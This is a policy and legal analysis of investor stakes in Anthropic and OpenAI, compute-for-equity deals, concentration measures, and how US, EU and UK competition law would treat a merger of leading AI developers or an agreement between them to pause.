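Anthropic's investors are better documented because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The final version listed Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had used their option to buy 147 million more shares. This lowered both stakes by about 0.15 percentage points.

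Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares. According to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these are identical to ordinary shares except that they carry only the votes the law requires and generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Seven suppliers, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares at the same price in a private sale. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Nvidia's $10 billion bought 0.91% of the company. Microsoft's $1 billion bought about 0.09%, but it had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, so its total holding is probably larger.

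OpenAI is still private, and the figures for its owners' stakes are rougher. In August, *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) still gave Microsoft's share as 27%, a figure from October 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI sold $110 billion of new shares at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*). In November, it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If Microsoft bought no shares in either round, its stake has fallen to about 23%.

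SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owns most of the chip designer Arm, has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Amazon completed a $50 billion investment for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia's $30 billion would have bought about 3.5% at February's price.

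| Stake | Size | Votes | Compute commitment | Exclusive terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 23% | Yes, but not for appointing directors | $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 | None since April 2026; keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | About 13% | As for Microsoft | Partner in the Stargate data centres | None known |
| Amazon in OpenAI | About 5% | As for Microsoft | $38 billion, raised by $100 billion in February 2026 | Only outside cloud that may sell OpenAI's Frontier platform for business agents |
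| Nvidia in OpenAI | About 3.5% | As for Microsoft | Five gigawatts of Nvidia systems | None known |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | None | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | None known |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | None | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | None known |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | At least 0.9% | Negligible | Mostly indirect, through cloud companies that use its chips | None known |
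| Microsoft in Anthropic | At least 0.09% | Negligible | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | None known |

None of these investors appoints a director at either developer. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in July 2024. Together, the four investors in the table hold about 45% of OpenAI's shares, or about 57% if the Foundation's shares don't count. Both figures are below the two-thirds vote that can remove some of OpenAI's directors.

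Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. It also holds interest-free notes, which are loans that convert into shares, and would own 23.6% if all of them were converted. A 12% cap on its ownership prevents that for now, but Amazon can waive the cap. Amazon already owns more than 12% of the outstanding shares, so the cap must be based on a broader share count.

Amazon has a strong financial reason to convert its remaining notes eventually. Converting them would give it shares worth about $128 billion at the offering price, while cash repayment by Anthropic would give it only about $5 billion. Amazon can also make room under the cap by selling some of its existing shares. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks large technology companies avoid controlling stakes only because control would raise red flags. That would explain why Amazon has not waived the cap,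 though Amazon has not given this reason.

### Following Amazon's money

In a compute-for-equity investment, the investor pays for its stake partly in computing capacity, or ties the investment to what the developer spends on its cloud or chips. Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic shows how the money moves. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes the terms:

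1. Amazon paid about $5 billion for non-voting preferred shares.
2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem.
3. As Anthropic reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity, it can draw up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. Amazon receives shares in return, or interest-free notes if the shares would take it over the cap.
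4. Anthropic uses the capacity to train and run its Claude models and pays Amazon for it. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a fee.

At an average of $11 billion a year, Anthropic's payments would equal Amazon's first $5 billion within six months and the full $20 billion within two years, and Amazon would still own the shares. Amazon also reports a profit when the shares rise in value. According to Lichtenberg, it recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic, in the first nine months of 2026.

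Even if Anthropic spends Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud services, Amazon still has to build data centres and pay for chips and electricity to supply them. Suppose a dollar of cloud services costs Amazon 70 cents to supply. If Anthropic spends the $20 billion with Amazon and would otherwise have spent it elsewhere, the shares cost Amazon $14 billion. If Anthropic would have bought the same services from Amazon anyway, the shares cost the full $20 billion.

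In these deals, the investor's money returns to it as revenue, so critics call them circular. That description fit better when developers had few customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Amazon's $20 billion would cover less than a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so Claude's paying customers will have to fund most of that spending.

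Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of quarterly rent payments, without handing over any cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is normally 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Anthropic gets chips before it has to pay for them, but it builds up a debt to a company it cannot easily replace.

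### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined earlier versions of these arrangements. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which leaves out many contract terms because they are confidential and does not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

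The staff found that the cloud companies had more influence than a small shareholder normally would. To varying degrees, they had rights to be consulted on certain business decisions and some rights of control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The cloud companies also received sensitive technical and financial information that competitors could not get.

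The staff thought these terms could make it costly for a developer to switch clouds and could reduce other developers' access to chips and engineers, but did not measure these effects. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chairman days later, partly dissented from the report.

Exclusivity has since weakened more than anything else the staff described. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, and Amazon is now a shareholder. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

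AI developers have in turn committed to spend heavily with cloud and chip companies. Rijo puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion, and Parekh puts OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined guaranteed minimums of about $279 billion, or 31% of its total. Several of its other commitments are easier to cancel or depend on future deliveries, so the total overstates what Anthropic must pay in all circumstances.

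The concern that cloud companies could learn AI developers' business information still applies. From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could help them develop competing products. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the study, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

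It is harder to tell what has happened to the consultation rights, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed. Under American disclosure rules, Anthropic's lists of principal holders and related parties cover investors with voting securities, so they leave out Amazon and Google, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Adding it Up*.

### How many developers are independent

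The United States still has five frontier developers that no other developer or supplier controls. If developers linked by any shareholding are counted as one group, only two groups remain. Google, Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI form one group, because Google owns part of Anthropic and has held shares in SpaceX since 2015, and Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is the other, leaving aside the investment funds that own a little of every large public company.

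Chinese developers have similar links. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot AI, reportedly paying partly in cloud credits. Later funding rounds have probably reduced its share.

A count of two is too low because it treats a 5% holding without control as a takeover. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) offers a more gradual measure, the modified HHI, which starts with what a partial owner has to gain. If firm B owns 14% of firm C, B receives 14 cents of every dollar of profit C makes. B therefore loses a little when it takes customers from C, so it competes somewhat less hard.

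O'Brien and Salop call a stake silent if it gives the holder no influence over the other firm. C's managers then ignore B's profits and compete as before. The addition to the HHI is:

fraction held × holder's market share × other firm's market share

In the six-firm market used earlier to explain the HHI, B has a 25% share and C has 20%. If B takes a silent stake of 14% in C, the index rises by 0.14 × 25 × 20 = 70 points, from 2,150 to 2,220. The effective number of developers falls from 4.65 to 4.50, whereas a full merger would reduce it to 3.17. Even a silent stake of 100% would add only 500 points, half as many as a merger, because C would still compete with B as hard as before.

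A stake that brings control has a far larger effect. If B could run C while receiving only 14% of its profits, B would gain by steering C's customers to itself, since other shareholders would bear 86% of C's losses. The formula then uses 0.14 + 1/0.14, or about 7.28, in place of 0.14. The index rises by about 3,640 points, more than three times the effect of a merger, and the effective number drops to 1.73. Company law limits how far a controlling shareholder can harm the others, but the large effect of control is why it matters so much that Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

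Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic add nothing to the index for competition between the two developers, as long as both stakes are silent. Neither developer profits from the other's success, and Amazon cannot tell either to compete less. The formula includes only the stakes' effect on Amazon's own Nova models, which compete with both developers.

### Pressure from suppliers and creditors

The formula gives the same 70 points whether or not B also supplies the chips C needs. Google does supply Anthropic, which expects to pay Google and others a further $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for capacity on Google-designed chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first. OpenAI has depended even more on one supplier. In an earlier instalment of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors calculated that about 81% of OpenAI's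 cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

A supplier doesn't need a stake to have this kind of power. SpaceX, for example, rents the Colossus processors to Anthropic but is not among its disclosed investors. SpaceX's share-sale prospectus put the rent at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. After later additions, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available in December 2026.

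The agreements' initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Either company can then cancel on 90 days' notice, so Musk could withdraw much of a rival's compute by mid-2027. However, SpaceX would lose a lot of money. Its AI unit, which includes X and xAI, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026), less than one month of Anthropic's payments even at the original price.

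Suppliers would have the most influence over a developer if it ran short of cash. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average roughly $34 billion a year, and it owes them even if its customers leave. Google's agreement also lets it defer funding tied to revenue targets, so a fall in sales could both reduce Anthropic's income and delay new funding. Google could then offer to reduce the bill in exchange for something Anthropic would normally refuse, such as exclusivity or a licence to its models.

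Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which Lichtenberg compares with the Anthropic stakes, is a precedent for such a bargain. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares when Apple was in serious trouble. As part of the wider agreement, Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. Apple stayed independent and later overtook Microsoft in value, but Microsoft gained an important commercial concession without voting rights.

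Anthropic is not close to such a crisis. The public offering and the private sale together came to almost $120 billion of shares, nearly all newly issued by Anthropic. The proceeds would cover the minimum payments to the three cloud companies for more than three years, even if Anthropic had no revenue. The danger would be greater for a developer that had made similar promises and could not sell shares.

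Developers can also protect themselves by taking money and compute from several competing companies. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so a threat from one supplier is less serious if another has spare capacity. The modified HHI does not account for this benefit. If firm A, with 30% of the six-firm market, also bought a silent 14% stake in C, the index would rise by another 84 points. But C might be safer with two competing backers than with one, because either could help it resist the other.

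This protection depends on spare capacity, which has been scarce, and on the backers having different interests. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and supply both, directly or indirectly. Each developer relies less on any single company than it used to, but the two now rely on more of the same companies. If a fall in demand left both developers unable to pay their bills, these companies would have a large say in whether both survived, and a merger could be the cheapest way to protect their investments.

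## Merger reviews by competition authorities

If investors and creditors pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to merge, competition authorities in several countries could try to stop the deal. No authority is known to have ruled on a merger of two leading AI developers. The authorities' decisions so far concern minority stakes and the hiring of teams, and they have let almost all of these deals stand, most often because the deals fell outside their powers.

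### The legal tests

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. The EU and the UK apply similar tests, but they differ on which deals companies must report and who decides. The American figures below come from Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

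| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which deals | Companies must report most acquisitions above $133.9 million | Companies must report a deal if, under the main test, their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each exceed €250 million in the EU | Reporting is mostly voluntary; the authority can review a deal if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million or the two sides together supply at least 25% of a product |
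| What the authority must show | The deal may substantially lessen competition | The deal would significantly impede effective competition | The deal would substantially lessen competition |
| Who decides | A federal judge, if an agency or a state sues | The European Commission; companies can appeal to the EU courts | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); companies can appeal to a tribunal |
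| First stage | 30 days | 25 working days | 40 working days |

American agencies do not formally approve mergers. A merger can go ahead if they let the waiting period expire without suing, and to block one they have to persuade a judge. The FTC used to bring many cases before its own in-house judge as well, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported in September 2026 that the agency now challenges mergers only in federal court. The European Commission and the UK's CMA can prohibit a merger themselves.

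An agency with doubts about a merger can demand more documents, which suspends the review deadline. Chambers notes that a typical response runs to millions of pages and may take several months. A trial would add more time. For two developers close to AGI, a year's delay could defeat the purpose of merging.

Merging AI developers might be tempted to start combining before the review ended. The fine for this is at most $54,540 a day, or about $20 million a year, which is trivial for companies of this size. A court could also order them to separate, but their researchers would still know what they had learned about each other's models.

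Companies with the same controlling owner generally don't have to report a merger to the agencies, an exemption that presumably covered SpaceX's purchase of xAI. But the agencies can investigate an unreported deal at any time, even years after it closes.

### The American presumption against large mergers

The government does not have to prove the harm from scratch if a merger makes a market much more concentrated. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued jointly with the FTC in December 2023, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal in either of two situations:

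- The HHI after the merger exceeds 1,800 and the merger raises it by more than 100 points.
- The merged company's market share exceeds 30% and the merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points.

The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further they exceed these thresholds. The FTC announced in 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration, and Chambers described them as still shaping reviews in July 2026. Michael Franchak, an FTC lawyer, said they help the agency assess AI deals in a volatile market (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

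In the six-firm example, a merger of A (30%) and B (25%) raises the HHI from 2,150 to 3,650 and cuts the effective number of developers to 2.74. The 1,500-point increase is 15 times the threshold, and the merged company's 55% share is far above 30%. The agencies would presume the merger illegal on both grounds.

The presumption would also cover most smaller mergers in this market, because the market's HHI is already above 1,800. Six firms can form 15 different pairs. Only two of these fall outside the presumption, the mergers of F (5%) with D or E (10% each), which raise the index by exactly 100 points. If D and F merged, the smallest remaining merger would combine their 15% with E's 10% and add 300 points. Once a small merger had left five developers, the presumption would therefore cover any further merger.

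The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge might apply a looser standard. The agencies' previous guidelines, from 2010, set the thresholds at an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200 points, which would catch nine of the 15 pairs. The 30% figure comes from a Supreme Court decision of 1963, but the merger in that case raised the HHI by roughly 600 points. The Court has issued no opinion on the merits of a merger case since 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024). A merger of A and B would exceed all these figures, so neither doubt would help them.

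A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably exceed the current thresholds too. Together they earn about $105 billion a year, while six Chinese developers together earn $11 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic split their revenue equally, and Google, SpaceX and Meta together earned $210 billion from their models (a deliberately high figure), OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 16% of the market. The merged company would have 32%, and the HHI would rise by about 520 points, which is enough to trigger the presumption.

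When market shares are hard to calculate, the agencies may count significant competitors instead of using revenue. This method suits frontier AI. By that count, the merger would reduce the number of American frontier developers from five to four.

### The companies' likely defences

**Efficiencies.** The companies could argue that pooling chips and researchers would give customers better and cheaper models. Chambers explains that they would have to show that these benefits are verifiable, would outweigh the harm to customers and could not be achieved without the merger. The last condition would be hard to meet for chips, since SpaceX already rents many to Anthropic without a merger. The companies would have a better argument for combining their research programmes, which would be harder to do by contract. They could also argue that a merger would save the cost of training two similar models,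 but authorities tend to give little weight to savings on fixed costs, which do not necessarily lower prices.

The main public benefit in the economic models of AI races is a safer race to AGI. This benefit fits this defence poorly because American agencies have traditionally considered only effects on competition. The companies could describe safety as part of a model's quality, but they would still have to explain why customers would get safer models from a developer with fewer rivals.

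The European Commission may become more receptive. Its draft merger guidelines make efficiencies a central part of the assessment, according to lawyers at Slaughter and May in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

An authority may allow an otherwise illegal merger if the target is a failing firm, meaning it would go out of business anyway. In the United States, the target must be about to run out of money, have no realistic prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and have looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. The FTC still applies these conditions strictly. In 2026 it objected to a sale of Fairfield Medical Center, which then found a less problematic buyer, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026).

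A leading AI developer in financial trouble would probably struggle to justify a merger with another frontier developer under the failing-firm defence, which generally requires that no buyer less harmful to competition is available. Amazon, Nvidia or a group of investment funds might want to buy the developer, and any of them would usually harm competition less than another frontier developer would. The defence would therefore be more likely to lead to a sale to a different buyer than to a merger between two leaders.

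A developer that is weak but not bankrupt could argue that its current market share overstates its future strength. In 1974 the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because the target had too few uncommitted reserves to compete for future contracts, whatever its current sales. A developer that cannot get enough chips to train its next model could make a similar argument.

**Competition from China and open-weight models.** The companies' best defence is probably to argue that the government has defined the market too narrowly. Suppose the six-firm example left out ten other developers, some Chinese and some offering open-weight models, which together were as large as the original six. Counting them would halve every original share. A and B would have 27.5% after merging, and the HHI would be about 1,160, so the merger would no longer meet either test for the presumption.

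The government would argue that open-weight models are not close substitutes for the most capable models, and that some American customers will not use Chinese models for security reasons. A judge would look at which models customers switch between. If companies moved their routine work to open-weight models whenever OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices, those models would belong in the same market. But they might do little to replace competition between the leading developers on the most difficult work, such as automated AI research.

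A ruling for Meta in November 2025 shows how much a case can depend on which companies count as competitors. The FTC had sued to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that Meta had bought them to protect a monopoly. Judge James Boasberg found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and TikTok did not yet exist when Meta made the purchases. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

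The ruling suggests that the government takes a risk by waiting to challenge a merger in a fast-changing market. To block a new merger, however, the government would not have to prove an existing monopoly, only a reasonable probability that the merger would substantially lessen competition. The government's defeat over purchases more than ten years old is therefore weak evidence that it would lose a challenge to a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic.

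### Decisions on stakes and hired teams

The actual reviews of AI deals have rarely got as far as these defences.

| Deal | Authority and date | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | Outside its powers | OpenAI did too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | No merger review | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
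| Microsoft–Inflection | UK, September 2024 | Cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Microsoft–Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Dropped | The member states withdrew their requests for a review |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Outside its powers | Anthropic's UK sales and the combined share were too small |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | Outside its powers | Google had no material influence |
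| Microsoft–Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | Outside its powers | Inflection did too little business in Germany |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Outside its powers | Microsoft's influence had not become control |
| Nvidia–Groq | US Justice Department, reported September 2026 | Under investigation | None yet |
| Nvidia–Hugging Face | US Justice Department, reported October 2026 | Under review | None yet |

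Microsoft's deal with Inflection produced the most detailed reasoning. The UK CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the deal as a merger even though Microsoft bought no shares. Microsoft had hired almost the whole team, gained its know-how and access to Inflection's technology, and could continue Inflection's work. The CMA added that hiring a team might count as a merger even without other assets. The German authority also considered the deal a merger in principle, so a company cannot rely on structuring a deal as an acqui-hire to avoid review in either country.

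The CMA then cleared the deal because it thought the deal would have little effect on competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few British users and had failed to sustain growth in their number. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a threat and could copy its features. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's model saw any advantage in it over established alternatives.

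But the CMA also found that Pi was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. A company that can train a model near the frontier can therefore be given little weight in a merger review because it has few customers. This approach is a sensible way to protect today's customers, but it gives less protection against a fall in the number of developers that could build AGI.

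In the cases about stakes, the CMA had to decide how much influence an investor had. British law recognises a merger when an investor gains material influence over a company's policy, and again when that influence grows into de facto control. The CMA believed Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it examined whether that influence had since become de facto control. It found that Microsoft had a "high degree" of influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, according to MLex's *Microsoft-OpenAI relationship detailed in text of UK watchdog's merger analysis* (2025).

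The inquiry took 15 months, and the law firm Macfarlanes notes that the two companies changed important terms of their partnership during that time. One change ended Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The inquiry may have encouraged this, though OpenAI also needed more chips than Microsoft could supply. Joel Bamford, who headed the CMA's merger work, warned that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

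Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached different conclusions about Amazon's and Google's influence over Anthropic. According to Data Phoenix, the CMA thought Amazon might have material influence but did not have to decide, because Anthropic was too small in Britain. The CMA found that Google did not have material influence, and the law firm Weil explains that it gave particular weight to the fact that Google's agreements to supply compute and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive.

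The first of these reasons no longer applies to Anthropic. If just 1% of its $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from the UK, its UK revenue for that quarter alone would exceed the current £100 million threshold. The CMA has only four months to act once a completed deal is public, so it probably cannot reopen the old investments. But it could examine a new one that gave Amazon or Google more influence.

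### Small targets after the Illumina ruling

A Court of Justice ruling in September 2024 took away much of the EU's ability to review purchases of small companies. Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, had bought Grail, which develops cancer tests and had no sales in the EU. The Commission reviewed the deal at the request of several member states and prohibited it. The Court ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests from member states whose own authorities had no power to review the deal.

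Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection on the same basis. They withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission dropped the case, although it too considered the deal a merger. The ruling makes it much harder for the Commission to protect start-ups that have talented researchers but almost no European sales.

The Commission can still review some deals below the usual thresholds, because some countries, including Italy and Denmark, can call in deals below their own thresholds and then refer them to it. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages AI chips, and the Commission cleared the deal in December 2024. National authorities can also investigate a purchase afterwards if the buyer already dominates a market. The ruling would not affect a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, which almost certainly exceed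 the EU's ordinary thresholds.

### American inquiries

American authorities have opened several inquiries into acqui-hires but are not known to have sued over any. Press reports in 2024 described FTC inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. According to the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*, the department is still investigating that deal, which Nvidia says supports innovation and leaves Groq independent.

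The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important route by which AI models reach users, and whether Nvidia could use that control to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Even a decision to block the purchase would reveal little about how the department would treat a merger of two leading developers, because Hugging Face mainly distributes other people's models.

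All these cases involve a small target, a partial stake or a supplier. A merger of two leading developers would combine direct competitors with large market shares, which is the kind of merger the law most clearly restricts. The many clearances so far are therefore no reason to expect authorities to clear one. If the government sued to block a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic on the evidence now available, it would probably win, unless the judge accepted a much broader definition of the market.

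### Politics, states and foreign authorities

It is less certain that the government would sue. Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, left in early 2026 amid reported disputes with more senior officials, according to Crowell's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement*. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward later began supervising the division directly. He has since argued that it would be unconstitutional for the department's leaders to simply defer to unelected officials.

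The FTC is no longer much of an independent check on mergers. A Supreme Court decision left it as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. One president can therefore influence both federal agencies that review mergers.

That influence could favour a merger presented as a way to beat China. In 2025 the Justice Department settled its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper, a rival maker of network equipment, shortly before trial. Axios reported that intelligence officials had supported the deal because it would help the companies compete with China's Huawei. When Reuters asked about Hugging Face, the department declined to comment but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue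 that a merger would help them compete with China.

A president could also oppose a merger. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, and his Justice Department sued in 2017 but lost. Companies that cannot predict the political response to a merger may not propose one. The law firm Covington (2025) describes a similar concern that the Biden administration's approach may have deterred some mergers before they were announced.

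State attorneys general can sue under the Clayton Act even if the federal agencies do nothing. They did so more often in 2026, when they challenged the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. They later settled the Paramount case. California would be the most important state for AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Under a new state law, companies based in California must send its attorney general a copy of their federal merger filing, so he would learn of a deal at the same time as the federal agencies.

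A state lawsuit can seriously hinder a merger but cannot block it unless a court agrees. A group of states sued in June 2019 to stop T-Mobile's merger with Sprint. The Justice Department approved the merger with conditions the next month, and the states lost their case in 2020. States have fewer economists and lawyers than the federal agencies, and a judge may ask why those agencies did not object. States might do better against a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, since the legal presumption against it would be strong and states can rely on the same court decisions as the federal government.

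Foreign authorities can stop an American merger too. The European Commission prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after the Justice Department had cleared it with conditions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in April 2023 and approved it six months later, after Microsoft gave up some rights. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it costly to leave Europe in order to merge, but the American government might press European authorities to allow the deal.

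China's merger authority has stopped deals by delaying approval as well as by blocking them. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP in 2018 after waiting almost two years for Chinese approval. China had leverage because Qualcomm made large sales there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, so Beijing would have less power over a merger between them. It would have much more power over a merger of two Chinese developers. In 2021 the authority blocked a merger of Huya and DouYu, the country's two largest video game streaming services, even though Tencent had a large stake in both and wanted to combine them.

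## Agreements between competitors to slow down or assist one another

Developers that want to stop racing could agree to slow down together without merging, or one could agree to stop and help another. In the United States, such agreements fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts are harsher on some of these agreements than on mergers, even though agreements are far easier to undo.

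### Bare promises, joint ventures and single firms

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, or automatically, without considering the companies' reasons or market shares. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Customers can sue for three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the managers, who face up to ten years in prison.

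A bare promise not to compete removes a competitor and creates nothing in return. In 1980, HBJ and BRG, two companies that taught bar exam courses, made such a promise. HBJ left the Georgia market and licensed its materials to BRG for a share of the revenue, and BRG agreed to stay out of other states. The price of a course in Georgia rose from $150 to more than $400. In Palmer v. BRG of Georgia (1990), the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal on its face.

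Courts examine a genuine joint venture more fully before deciding whether it is illegal. Texaco and Shell combined their refining and petrol sales in the western United States in a company called Equilon, which charged one price for both brands. Station owners sued for price fixing. In Texaco v. Dagher (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the pricing was not automatically illegal, because the two owners had pooled their capital and shared the risk, so Equilon was setting the price of its own products.

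After a full merger, section 1 no longer applies to what happens inside the company. The Supreme Court held in Copperweld v. Independence Tube (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they have a single economic interest. Two developers that had merged could therefore close one of their training programmes without making an agreement in the legal sense, though competition authorities would first have to clear the merger.

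Competitors do not get this protection merely by owning a company together. National Football League teams licensed their trademarks through a joint company, and in American Needle v. NFL (2010) the Court held that they could still conspire, because they remained separate businesses with separate interests. Developers that set up a joint laboratory while competing everywhere else would be in a similar position.

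### An assist clause put into effect

Suppose OpenAI carried out its assist clause by ending its own training and giving staff and compute to Anthropic. The clause is not an agreement with anyone, so OpenAI could decide on its own to stop training without breaking section 1. But it could hardly transfer researchers and chips without an agreement with Anthropic.

The outcome would then depend on whether the promise to stop was part of a real combination of resources. Courts allow ancillary restraints, which are restrictions reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the same people and chips cannot work on two models at once, and that Anthropic would not show its methods to a company still training a competing model. These are good arguments for pausing training while the project lasts, but they would not justify a promise to close ChatGPT or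 to stay out of AI permanently.

| What OpenAI does | Probable treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Stops training without any understanding with a rival | Section 1 does not apply |
| Promises Anthropic that it will stop, and contributes nothing else | Automatically illegal |
| Lends staff and chips for safety research but keeps training its own models | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
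| Stops training and pools staff and chips in a joint project | Rule of reason if the project needs the promise to stop; merger law may also apply |
| Sells its models, chips and research operation to Anthropic | Merger law |

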